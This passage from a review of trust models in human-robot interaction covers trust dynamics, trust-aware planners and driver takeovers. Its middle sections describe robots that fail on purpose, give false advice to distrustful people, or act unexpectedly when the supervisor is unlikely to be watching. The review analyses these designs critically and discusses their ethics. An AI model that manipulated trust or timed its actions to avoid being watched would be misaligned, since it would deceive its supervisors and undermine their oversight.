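T is trust, P is performance, A is the share of trust that carries over to the next step, B is the effect of performance on trust, and G is a constant added at each step. The coefficients change when P changes sign. Additional rules keep trust within the scale.

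The 51 participants supervised a simulated swarm that searched a square region for 30 survivors. They could widen the formation to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and the model treats these changes as interventions. P compares the recent rate of finding survivors with the longer-term rate. Participants reported increases and decreases in trust during the search, and the simulation paused if they made no report for 45 seconds. The model was fitted to data from the first full session and tested on data from the second.

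Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person, to everyone together, and to three groups formed by comparing A in bad spells with A in good spells. They called the groups ambivalent (59.2 percent), pessimistic (32.6 percent) and optimistic (8.2 percent). These match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, which suggests two participants dropped out of this part of the analysis.

| Group | A, bad spells | A, good spells | B, bad spells | B, good spells |
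|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 0.998 | 0.997 | 24.2 | 8.88 |
| Pessimistic | 0.988 | 0.997 | −2.72 | −4.78 |
| Optimistic | 0.996 | 0.971 | 202 | 114 |

The choice between individual, group and population coefficients matters because a robot needs far less data to assign a new supervisor to a group than to fit a personal model. Williams and colleagues argue for groups, but they compare the models only by the largest error for any one person. This error was smaller in all three group models than in the population model, so grouping helped the worst-predicted person. It was also smaller in the pessimistic and optimistic models than in the individual models, which Williams and colleagues attribute to personal models fitting quirks of the first session. That may be true, but the largest error among 4 or 16 people will usually be smaller than the largest error among all participants, whichever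 model is used.

A second equation in the paper models the supervisor's chosen formation width as a linear function of trust. Williams and colleagues fitted its coefficients but do not report how well it predicted the widths supervisors chose. As with the Beta model, the published results cover only trust.

### Do failures weigh more than successes?

The groups depend only on A, while the reaction to performance is in B, so the 59.2 percent does not show that most people respond equally to good and bad performance. In the ambivalent group, a given shortfall in performance lowers trust 2.7 times as much as an equal surplus raises it. Williams and colleagues note this difference and take it as a reason to keep the switch.

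The other labels are also unreliable. The pessimistic group's values of B are negative, so in the model better performance pushes trust down. When this group's trust is at 50 out of 100, the model predicts that it will rise faster while the robot performs badly than while it performs well. Most likely, the performance measure missed whatever these people were responding to.

More direct evidence comes from the picture-memory experiment, in which Yang and colleagues recorded how trust changed after every trial. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points out of 100, and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because if an adviser is right four times out of five, trust can stay level only if each failure lowers it four times as much as each success raises it. This can't be the full explanation, since it implies a much larger gap at 90 percent reliability than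 at 70, and Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes.

They also found that some failures reduced trust more than others. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they stuck to their answer and got it right. Right advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. The Beta model gives every failure the same weight, whether or not it did any harm.

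The model's fitted weights don't reliably show whether failures affect trust more than successes do. Guo and Yang found that failures had the larger weight for most of their participants, and across Chung and Yang's 130 people the weights averaged 1.64 for a success and 2.57 for a failure. But the 25 disbelievers account for that gap, and without them the averages would be about 1.9 and 1.6. The ratio of the weights sets the level at which trust settles in this model, so fitting someone whose trust is always low requires a high failure weight, even if they react little to each failure. With the average values for each group, a first failure lowers a disbeliever's trust by about 0.003, slightly less than it lowers a Bayesian decision maker's.

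*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) separates how surprising an outcome is from how much a person learns from it. Over 50 trials, 200 people saw an AI's answers with its stated confidence and judged whether each answer was right. The fitted model changes a person's baseline trust by the surprise (the difference between the outcome and what the person expected) times a learning rate. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. When it was underconfident, the rate was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. The two rates were closer together when the AI's confidence was well calibrated.

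These participants earned a bonus for judging an adviser that was right half the time, which is quite different from supervising a robot that might break something. But the reversal is hard to reconcile with a fixed rule that failures affect trust more than successes. Whether a success or a failure changed trust more depended on what the person had been led to expect, so a robot that uses the same pair of weights for every supervisor and task will mispredict trust in some cases.

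## 2020 to 2023: robots that lower, exploit or rebuild trust

A robot that can predict how its successes and failures will change someone's trust can also succeed or fail on purpose to change that trust. In the 2018 experiments, the arm moved the bottles first so that people would later let it take the glass. The arm never dropped anything, so any gain in trust helped the team. Chen and colleagues also calculated that if the arm usually dropped the glass, the planner would sometimes have the arm fail on purpose.

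### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues set the chance of dropping the glass at 0.9. Letting the arm try then scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while an intervention scores 0, so the team does best if the person steps in. Initially, the planner could only change the order of the objects. It put the glass first because people are most likely to intervene before they have seen the arm succeed.

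Chen and colleagues then allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The new policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person takes the can, the robot infers that trust is already low and has no need to fail on purpose. If the person lets the arm take it, the robot infers that trust is high, fails with the bottles to lower that trust, and reaches for the glass last, when the person will probably stop it.

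The smaller bottle reward makes this plan much easier to justify. Failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes an intervention at the glass about 12 percentage points more likely. With the original reward, it would lose up to 3 points, and the intervention would have to become about 38 percentage points more likely.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, at about 0.06 standard deviations. The trust-maximising robot took the glass first, partly because a failure reduces trust less when trust is still low. The comparison does not isolate how much the deliberate failures affected the score, because that would require testing a robot that maximised points but could not fail on purpose.

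Chen and colleagues did not test this policy with people. Their simulated people react to a staged failure as they would to a real one, because the model assumes that nobody expects the robot to deceive them. Trust may also recover quickly. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot moving objects and had them bet on the robot or a coin toss. Later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure. A robot might therefore have to repeat its staged failures to keep its supervisor wary for a long time.

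In the closest experiment with people, from *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), ten volunteers used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pole on a cart. One version of the robot always helped, while the other pushed the wrong way at the start so that the person would take over. People did more of the work with the second version, but the pole stayed upright less of the time.

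They also misread the robot, as their agreement that it was trying to keep the pole upright fell from 5.6 to 3.5 on a 7-point scale. Yet they felt they understood its goal about as well as before (5.1 against 5.5, not a significant difference). In this work, trust means assuming that the robot's actions are not meant to influence you, not confidence in its ability. The experiment shows that a robot can prompt people to take over by performing badly on purpose, but it did not test whether the robot could judge when this was worthwhile.

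### When a distrustful person does the opposite

Chen and colleagues' robot lowers trust so that a person will intervene to protect the glass. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Yaohui Guo, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang found a different reason to lower trust, which depends on what people do when they distrust the robot's advice.

In their simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot enters each site first and advises the person whether to put on protective gear, which is slow but prevents injury. Combining injury and lost time gives these costs:

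| | Gear on | Gear off |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Trust follows the Beta model, with weights of 10 for good advice and 20 for bad advice. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, t. Guo, Shi and Yang compare two assumptions about what the person does otherwise. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and relies on an earlier, less accurate estimate of the danger. In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot advises.

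The difference matters because it determines how advice changes behaviour. Compared with advising against gear, advising the person to wear it changes the probability that they do so by:

$$\text{disuse: } t \qquad\qquad \text{reverse psychology: } t - (1 - t) = 2t - 1$$

The first expression is never negative, so honest advice never makes the person less likely to do the right thing. The second is negative whenever trust is below 0.5, and the person then does the right thing more often if the robot gives the wrong advice.

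Suppose the robot estimates a 6 percent chance of a threat. The expected loss is about 12 without gear and 51 with it, so the person should leave the gear off. If trust is 0.3 and the person follows the reverse-psychology model, honest advice leads to an expected loss of 39, while advising the person to wear the gear reduces it to 24.

The misleading advice will probably turn out to be wrong, which lowers trust further. This helps the robot, because a person with no trust always does the opposite of what the robot advises and is as easy to steer as one with complete trust. Since bad advice changes trust faster than good advice, the planner also misleads some people whose trust is slightly above 0.5, to push their trust towards the low end. The planner does none of this under the disuse model.

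### What it costs to reward trust

To discourage this manipulation, Guo, Shi and Yang add a bonus to the task reward whenever the robot's advice proves right and so raises trust:

$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{trust rises at site } k], \qquad \lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1 + e^{0.5k}}$$

R_m is the task reward and k is the site number. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last.

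In the example above, honest advice earns the bonus 94 percent of the time and misleading advice 6 percent of the time. At the first site, this difference is worth about 27 points to the robot, more than the 15 it gives up by being honest. By the fifth site, the difference is worth only about 5 points. A robot that considered each site on its own would be honest at the first and misleading at the fifth if trust were still 0.3. The full planner also considers later sites, but it still manipulates a distrustful person at the last one.

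The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions in which the robot is accurate, people follow the reverse-psychology model, and the robot assumes they do. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | Robot's reward | Task score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Task only | −798 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | Task and trust | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Task only | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Task and trust | −833 | 0.35 |

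The bonus lowers the score by only 3 points when people start with high trust, but by 65 when they start with low trust. With a less accurate robot, the reductions are 2 and 51 points. For people who start with low trust, the bonus prevents the decline in trust, but trust ends only slightly above its starting level.

The bonus can also protect against a wrong assumption about people. If a robot expects reverse psychology but distrustful people ignore the robot instead, its score from low starting trust is −809, compared with −711 for a robot that assumes correctly. Adding the bonus raises the first robot's score to −763.

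Reverse psychology is a doubtful assumption. Guo, Shi and Yang support it with research on how people deal with each other, and did not test it on people working with a robot. Someone who distrusts a threat detector may well ignore it, but in the model a completely distrustful person removes their protective gear because the robot told them to wear it. The simulation shows that a planner will exploit such people if they exist, and that a small change in the trust-behaviour model can turn an honest policy into a manipulative one.

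The designer also has to decide how large the bonus should be. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give a way to limit its cost in advance. They assign a value, Φ, to every state of trust and pay the robot for changes in that value:

$$\text{bonus} = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{present state})$$

Here γ is the discount factor. When the discounted bonuses are summed over a mission of N sites, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving γᴺ times the final value minus the starting value. The bonus can therefore change the robot's choices only through the state in which the mission ends. By limiting how much Φ can vary between possible final states, the designer keeps the expected loss in task reward to at most a chosen amount, ε.

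They tested this on the same kind of search mission, again with simulated people who follow the reverse-psychology model. With ε at 0, the robot misled people whose trust was below about half. It was honest with more of them at 30, and in most cases at 300. The worst outcome at one site is a loss of 110, so the designer had to accept a large possible loss to get mostly honest advice. The actual losses stayed within the limits.

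### Expected plans first, cheaper plans later

*Trust-Aware Planning*, by Zahra Zahedi and colleagues at Arizona State University, deals with a supervisor who may not be watching the robot. The robot and the supervisor have different information, such as two maps of a building that don't match. The robot can take the route the supervisor expects, or a more efficient one that looks wrong on the supervisor's map. A supervisor who sees the robot take the more efficient route may stop it, even though the route would work.

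The model has several levels of trust, four in the tests, and the planner chooses a type of plan for each level. Unlike Chen and colleagues' planner, it treats trust as known, for instance because the supervisor has answered questions about it. Its central assumption is that at trust level i the supervisor watches with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. The expected plan always raises trust by one level, unless trust is already at the top. In the version used in the tests, the cheapest plan changes trust as follows:

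$$P(\text{up one level}) = 1 - \omega(i), \qquad P(\text{down one level}) = \omega(i)$$

If the supervisor doesn't watch a task, they see that the robot reached its goal but not how, so their trust rises unless it is already at the highest level. If the supervisor is watching, the robot's most efficient plan lowers trust, and the robot may also incur a penalty for not finishing.

The robot does what the supervisor expects when trust is low, because the supervisor will probably be watching, but it can usually follow a more efficient plan unseen when trust is high. In the building task, most settings of the model produced a policy that uses the expected plan at the two lower trust levels and the most efficient plan at the two higher ones. In another simulation, a Mars rover switched to the most efficient plan only at the highest trust level. Starting from the lowest level, its expected discounted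 cost was 179, compared with 416 for a robot that always used the expected plan.

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants either watched the robot or earned 100 extra points by labelling images. They gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal, lost 200 if it failed, and got 50 if they stopped it for doing something wrong. After each round, they answered Muir's four trust questions, and their answers determined the next task.

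The results support the monitoring assumption. In the groups whose robots did not plan around trust, the estimated probability of watching was 72 percent at the lowest level of trust, then 64, 52 and 23 percent at the higher levels. These are averages over different people and tasks, so they do not measure how much less one person would watch as their trust rose.

The robot that planned around trust had an average total cost of 156, counting both its movements and the time people spent watching, compared with 3,170 for the robot that always took the expected route. Much of this gap comes from the task assigned at the highest level of trust, where the expected route had a cost of 500 on the robot's map and the lowest-cost route had a cost of 19. The gap could be much smaller in a building where the two routes have similar costs.

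Trust in the last round, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.74 for the robot that planned around trust, 0.55 for one that chose between the two routes at random, and 0.39 for one that always took the most efficient route. Trust rose faster with the robot that always took the expected route, but the difference was not significant in this small sample.

The analysis left out everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. Judging by the reported statistics, this removed 27 of the 79 people, including 8 of the 18 whose robot always took the expected route. Some of them may have stopped watching because they trusted the robot, which the model predicts. Removing them makes the expected-route robot seem to take more effort to supervise than it did, and the remaining groups are no longer fully random samples.

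### How much watching is enough

Zahedi had earlier studied the same situation from the supervisor's side in *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019), which describes a robot that delivers coffee and a parcel. Carrying both on one tray saves a trip, but some supervisors consider this unsafe because the coffee could spill on the parcel. The robot doesn't know which kind of supervisor it has, and will use one tray if it expects not to be caught.

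For the robot, two separate trips cost 17.8. Carrying both together costs 13.5 if nobody stops it and 26.5 if a watching supervisor objects. If such a supervisor watches the delivery with probability m, separate trips are the cheaper choice when:

$$26.54\,m + 13.54\,(1 - m) > 17.8, \qquad \text{so } m > 0.33$$

Watching about a third of the time is therefore enough to keep this robot to the safe plan. Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to divide an hour between watching the robot and grading papers for pay. On the first attempt, 18 watched more than necessary, 9 watched too little and 5 came close to the best split. Most moved closer to it over five attempts as they saw the results.

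This threshold protects the supervisor only if the robot cannot predict when they will be watching. A robot that tracks trust can predict this, and can also act to make watching less likely. In the later study, people at the highest level of trust watched in only 23 percent of rounds. The costs there were different, so the one-third threshold does not apply directly, but the result shows how a supervisor who trusts the robot too much could watch too rarely to keep it to the safe plan.

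### Calibration or deception

Chen and colleagues defend deliberate failure as a way to calibrate trust, or match it to what the robot can do. A person who would let the arm take the glass trusts it too much, and the staged failures lead that person to step in before the glass breaks. The robot's objective is also the same as the person's. Their robot arm could not speak, so it could not warn the person instead.

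But although the person is right to distrust the arm with the glass, the failures also mislead them into distrusting it with the bottles, which it can handle perfectly well. The model does not capture this error because it has only one trust score for all objects. Calling the policy "calibration" is therefore only partly accurate, even if the policy improves the result.

A robot that can communicate can adjust people's trust more honestly. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that robots should align trust with their true capabilities by sharing their limitations and how confident they are. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) describes spoken, visual and other cues that can lower excessive trust or repair trust that is too low. With a warning light that led people to take the glass, the arm could avoid breaking it and still collect the points for the bottles.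 Chen and colleagues' planner chose to fail because its designers had not given it a way to warn people.

Losey and Sadigh offer a different defence, that misleading rehabilitation patients into taking over may be good for them because a robot that helps too much can leave them with too little to do. In one of their simulations, of a person and a robot pushing a table, the misleading robot reduced the costs for both.

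In their other example, a person and a robot set a table, and each would rather the other carried the plates. The robot can carry two plates at a time but brings only one, so the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches more plates. In one version, this raises the robot's reward from 2.4 to 2.8 and cuts the person's from 4 to 2, and three plates reach the table instead of four. The same planning method can therefore help or exploit a person, depending on how closely the robot's reward matches that person's interests.

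Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about a rescue team in which one member misleads another to help the team, for example by falsely reporting that an area has already been searched. Opinion split into two camps, for and against such deception. People judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so, but were more accepting when the robot was misled. Support for several of the deceptions fell when the teammate was likely to find out.

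Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such deception with doctors who withhold the truth for a patient's benefit. They question how people could consent to being deceived, and argue that deception causes cumulative harm, because once people know that it is common they stop trusting the deceiver, just as a placebo stops working if patients no longer believe their doctors. This is also a practical problem for planners. If supervisors learn that a robot sometimes fails on purpose, they can no longer judge its abilities from its failures, and a model fitted to people who assumed failures were genuine will mispredict the supervisors' reactions. Guo, Shi and Yang likewise warn that manipulation may help in the short term but eventually lead people to stop using the robot.

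*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes robots as problematic if they involve deception or violate the Kantian requirement of respect for humanity. On this view, a higher team score would not by itself justify the staged failures.

Deliberate failure at least makes the supervisor more alert. If the robot has misjudged its own ability, a wary person is more likely to catch the mistake. The policy in *Trust-Aware Planning* has the opposite effect. It involves no staged failures or false advice, but it saves unexpected plans, which a supervisor would question, for the times when the supervisor is least likely to be watching.

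Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is acceptable only if the robot's model of the task is correct. They assume it is, so that an unwatched robot will not cause a catastrophe. For cases where the model might be wrong, they suggest adding a small chance of failure when nobody is watching, with a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust, so that the robot no longer seeks complete trust. The designer would then have to estimate how often the robot is wrong, but unwatched rounds provide little evidence about that unless the mistake also prevents the robot from reaching its goal.

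## 2021 to 2026: trust and takeovers in automated cars

Many cars on sale can steer and keep their distance by themselves, but the driver must supervise them and can take over at any moment. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) applied Chen and colleagues' approach to such a car. The resulting planner uses a trust-POMDP to choose a route, taking into account how likely the driver is to take over at each incident on the way.

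### Routes that leave the pedestrian until last

Each stretch of road on their map has at most one incident: a pedestrian crossing, an obstacle in the lane, or an oncoming truck in the next lane. The car knows which incident lies on each stretch and scores points as follows:

| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car succeeds | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

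An empty stretch earns 5 points. Manual driving earns nothing at an incident because the designers wanted to leave drivers free to read or use their phones. Letting the car handle a pedestrian therefore earns more on average than driving manually whenever the car's chance of success is above 75 percent, which is far too low a threshold for a real crossing. The low threshold did not affect the choice of route, because Sheng and colleagues assumed that the car always succeeds.

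The data used to fit the model came from 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched videos of a simulated drive from the driver's seat. At each of nine incidents, participants said whether they would take over, watched what happened next, and answered Muir's four trust questions. For ethical reasons, none of the videos showed a crash or a near miss. The data therefore cover how trust changes after a success or a takeover, but not after a failure.

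The trust dynamics model has the same linear form as Chen and colleagues' model, with separate coefficients for each incident and each choice. Trust tended to rise when people let the car keep driving, and to stay level or fall when they took over.

The trust-behaviour model also keeps the earlier formula, which is based on the points the driver expects if the car carries on. Sheng and colleagues plot the fitted curves without listing the values. In these curves, takeovers become less likely as trust rises, and they are most likely for the pedestrian and least likely for the truck. Because of the formula, the predicted chance of a takeover can't fall below 5 percent for the pedestrian, 12 percent for the obstacle or 27 percent for the truck, whatever the driver's trust.

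The model with trust had a log-likelihood of −359.37, compared with −446.83 for the model without it. If these figures cover all 900 decisions, the model with trust assigned people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 67 percent, and the model without it assigned 61 percent. The log-likelihood difference of 87 is much larger than Chen and colleagues' difference of 3, and too large to be explained by a few extra parameters. But the trust ratings may mainly distinguish people who often take over from people who seldom do, and Sheng and colleagues do not report testing the model on new people.

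The planner with trust chose a route with the truck first, then an empty stretch, the obstacle and the pedestrian. The trust-free planner chose a route with the truck and pedestrian swapped. In the trust-free model, as with Chen and colleagues' myopic robot, order does not affect interventions. The trust-free planner also does not discount later points, so both routes have the same expected score in that model, and it could equally well have chosen the other one.

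Sheng and colleagues then tested the routes on 22 people in a driving simulator with a moving seat, 11 on each route. An alarm and a text message announced each incident. People on the trust-based route took over less often and scored more points (F = 9.14, which gives p ≈ 0.007 and a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations). They also tended to answer survey questions about safety and reliability more favourably, though Sheng and colleagues report no significance tests for those answers.

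None of the 22 drivers on the two routes took over for the truck. The formula gives each driver at least a 27 percent chance of taking over, and even at that minimum, a result of no takeovers would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments. The model put the incidents in the right order, but its takeover probability for the truck was too high.

Trust also changed in ways that a count of the car's successes would not predict. On the trust-based route, it rose after the truck and on the empty stretch, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian. On the other route, it fell sharply at the pedestrian and recovered slowly. The car never failed, so either the takeovers lowered trust or risky incidents can lower it even when the car handles them.

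Drivers may also care about distance. In a further analysis, the route that maximised trust at the destination was not the shortest, and giving trust and distance equal weight produced a third route. Distance is in units of ten miles, so equal weights imply that one point of trust on the 7-point scale is worth a ten-mile detour. The designer has to justify this trade-off because the planner does not choose the weights.

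### A requirement on the belief about trust

A planner that adds up points can accept very low trust if the route earns enough elsewhere. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead give the car a requirement, and the planner maximises the probability of meeting it. In one example, the car must visit intersections G, J and L in that order. Trust must never be too low on the way, and on arrival at L the car must consider it at least as likely as not that trust is 6 or 7. In symbols:

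$$\varphi = (\neg\,\text{LOW})\;\mathsf{U}\;\Diamond\big(G \wedge \Diamond(J \wedge \Diamond(L \wedge \text{HIGH}))\big)$$

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ◇ means "at some point from now on", and U means "until". G, J and L are true when the car is at those intersections. LOW and HIGH are statements about the car's belief, b, which gives a probability to each trust level from 1 to 7:

$$\text{LOW}: 1 - b(1) < 0 \qquad\qquad \text{HIGH}: 0.5 - b(6) - b(7) < 0$$

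HIGH is true when the car gives the top two levels a combined probability above one half. LOW, as printed, is true only when the lowest level has a probability above 1, which is impossible. The ban on low trust therefore never rules anything out, and only the order of visits and the final level of trust matter. A threshold such as b(1) > 0.2 would make the ban effective.

To find a policy, Yu and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton, which tracks how much of the requirement the car has met, such as "G visited, J still to come". They add this progress to the planner's state. The problem is then to maximize the probability of reaching a state where the requirement is met. A modified version of the usual POMDP methods can solve it by narrowing the upper and lower bounds on that probability.

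They used the models fitted to the 100 online participants to calculate a best success probability of 84 percent for this requirement and 73 percent for a second one with different intersections. In a driving simulator, 18 of 21 people's trips met the first requirement and 17 met the second. These results agree with the predictions, but with only 21 people, the first result is consistent with any true rate from about 64 to 97 percent.

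Each participant also drove the shortest routes, which ignored trust. Across both requirements, 85 percent of trips with the planner succeeded and trust averaged 4.60 out of 7, compared with 77.5 percent and 4.39 without it. These rates correspond to 34 and 31 trips out of 40, although 21 people should have made 42 trips of each kind. A difference of three trips is weak evidence, because even if the planner had done better every time the two routes had different outcomes, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided one time in four.

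The test also relied on the car's belief to decide whether final trust was high enough. If the trust dynamics model overestimates trust, the car can meet the requirement while the driver remains wary. Some participants said they would have trusted the car more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians, but the model records only whether the car succeeded.

### Tracking a driver's trust with a Kalman filter

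Sheng and colleagues' model estimates trust from the driver's own rating. Yu and colleagues' planner updates its trust estimate from the incidents, the driver's takeovers and the car's performance. Neither model uses the driver's behavior between incidents. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a trust estimator that uses three other signals. They had 80 people supervise a simulated car while searching a second screen for the letter Q among many Os, with a cash bonus for high scores. The car warned of obstacles but could not steer around them, so the driver had to take over. For some participants, the car also gave false alarms, missed obstacles or did both.

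The model updates trust, T, after each such event:

$$T_{k+1} = a\,T_k + b_L L_k + b_F F_k + b_M M_k + u_k, \qquad y_k = c\,T_k + w_k$$

L, F and M mark whether the event was a correct alarm, a false alarm or a miss. The three signals in y are the share of time spent looking at the second screen, the share of time spent using the automation, and the rate of scoring points in the search task. The terms u and w are random errors. A Kalman filter first predicts trust from the event and then corrects the prediction, T⁻, by a fraction of the difference between the observed and expected signals:

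$$\hat T = T^- + K\,(y - c\,T^-)$$

The gain, K, is larger when the signals are more reliable relative to the prediction. Because every error follows a normal distribution, the filter stores its estimate as just a mean and a spread.

The researchers fitted the model to 76 people and tested it on the other four. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical error was below 10 points for one person and below 20 for the other three. They calculated the trust values for comparison by asking participants after each event how much their trust had changed, and counting each step on a five-point answer scale as 3 points. One event could therefore change this value by at most 6 points, which is small compared with these errors. The test gives a rough indication of how well the filter estimated a person's general level of trust, but provides little evidence of whether it could follow changes in that trust.

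After a false alarm, one participant reported less trust, but the estimate rose because they then used the automation more, looked at the second screen more and scored better. These changes may have reflected growing skill at the search task, or the participant's behaviour may not have followed their trust. The experiment also could not show whether the estimate predicts interventions, because the obstacles forced most takeovers.

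Other researchers use different signals or represent belief differently. *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* estimates trust from how people drive during traffic events. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) uses signals from the body, but says real use would need better performance and suggests adapting a group model to each driver. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) uses set-based estimation for automated driving, keeping a range of possible values instead of a probability for each.

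### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, recorded during ordinary driving. About 60 percent coincided with a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light or sign. Many of these had little to do with distrust, so a model that treats every takeover as evidence of low trust would wrongly infer low trust from them.

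Wang and Zhou also tried to predict takeovers while the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead. Their main variable was looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. A car that is 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.1 per second, and would hit it in 10 seconds if neither changed speed. They fitted a braking model to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to calculate, at each moment, how a person would have driven over the previous second. If the automated car's looming was 0.01 per second higher than it would have been with that person driving, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher.

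The model has no trust variable. Given one interval that ended in a takeover and one that did not, it ranked the one with the takeover as riskier 76.5 percent of the time. Without the comparison to human braking, the figure was 75.6 percent, so most of the model's accuracy came from simpler measures of the traffic situation. Because Wang and Zhou selected the episodes without takeovers separately, the model cannot give the probability of a takeover per hour of driving.

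Predicting takeovers earlier is much harder. In *BATON* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues used 1,793 real takeovers to distinguish two tasks. In the first, a program uses pedal and steering data to predict whether the automation will switch off within three seconds. In the second, the program receives no driver inputs, and its data end at least a second before the driver acts.

The best program scored 0.514 on the first task, compared with 0.120 for random guessing, and 0.070 on the second, compared with 0.035. If the designer allows one false alarm per hour, the programs can detect 28 percent of takeovers in the first task and at most 2 percent in the second. Most of the apparent success at prediction therefore comes from recognising a takeover that has already begun. The same may be true of Xu's figures for OPTIMo, because the model used data from the same window in which it predicted an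 intervention.

The programs used video of the road and cabin, the driver's head position, and the car's driver-monitoring data. Longer recordings and larger models did not help much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recordings lack the necessary information, and suggest measuring gaze or physiology in more detail. Neither collection includes trust ratings, so researchers cannot use either to test whether an estimate of trust would help.

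### When the car can ask questions

Even with better sensors, the meaning of a driver's behaviour may remain unclear if the car prompted it. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), Lu Feng, who worked on both planners described above, examines cars that can hold a conversation. In one example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The glance may show understanding or mere compliance, and the answer may express trust in the car or readiness to drive.

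A driver may also trust the car to drive while being unable to resume control, or distrust it while being fully able to take over. Gaze, physiology and workload can help to estimate readiness to take over, but even a good estimate of either readiness or trust is not enough to infer the other.

Feng argues that existing models remain a useful starting point, but researchers must check them again when the car chooses what to say. In a Bayesian filter, the description of the situation would have to include the car's earlier questions. A single trust score may also not be enough. A driver may welcome the car's route suggestions but refuse to let it handle a difficult manoeuvre, and Feng notes that fitting trust dynamics to route planning does not show how a model performs across both functions. Separate scores are worth adding only if they predict choices that a refitted single score would miss.

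### Fitting a model without danger

Lee and See define trust as requiring vulnerability, which a simulator can only partly provide. Sheng and colleagues' planner assigns a penalty of 9 points for hitting a pedestrian, but nobody in the simulator could hurt anyone. The Michigan researchers acknowledge that their participants may have felt less vulnerable than they would in a real car, but cite evidence that people generally behave similarly in real and simulated environments.

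In the truck study, the model fitted to online videos failed to predict what people did in the simulator, which suggests that takeover rates can differ even between two safe settings. Xu's models were also less accurate for a real vehicle than for a simulated drone. In both cases, the task and the participants changed along with the danger, so neither comparison isolates the effect of danger.

Simulators are better suited than road recordings to finding out which conditions make takeovers more likely, because researchers can show every driver the same pedestrian, change one thing at a time, and let the car fail without injuring anyone. When a driver brakes in a road recording, Wang and Zhou cannot tell what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. Many of the recorded drivers are also volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, and may trust automation more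 than most people do.

A reasonable compromise would be to learn the model's form in a simulator, then refit its takeover probabilities on real roads, with occasional trust ratings to check the hidden variable. Changing only the trust coefficients would not be enough for Sheng and colleagues' model, because its formula keeps the probability of a takeover for the truck at 27 percent or more, however much the driver trusts the car.

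## 2023 to 2025: asking for help before the supervisor steps in

The planners for the table-clearing arm and the automated car could delay a risky moment, but they could not hand over the task when it came. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava's grocery robot can ask for help, which takes some of the supervisor's time but avoids an interruption. In 2024, they fitted a trust model to the behaviour of 33 people, used it to decide when the robot should ask, and tested the result on new people.

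### Two levels of trust

An object is hard to collect if an obstacle blocks the arm's direct path to it, and easy otherwise. Without interruption, the robot collects 97 percent of easy objects and 75 percent of hard ones. The team scores 3 points for a success, loses 4 for a failure, gets 1 when the robot asks for help, and gets nothing when the supervisor interrupts. An uninterrupted attempt is worth 2.79 points on average for an easy object and 1.25 for a hard one. Since asking for help scores 1 point, trying a hard object gives a higher immediate score on average only if the supervisor is more than 80 percent likely to let the robot carry on.

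Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava recruited 39 students for the first experiment and excluded six who were inattentive or did not follow instructions. Each of the remaining 33 supervised 71 attempts, 41 easy and 30 hard. The robot asked for help at random, on a tenth of the easy attempts and a third of the hard ones.

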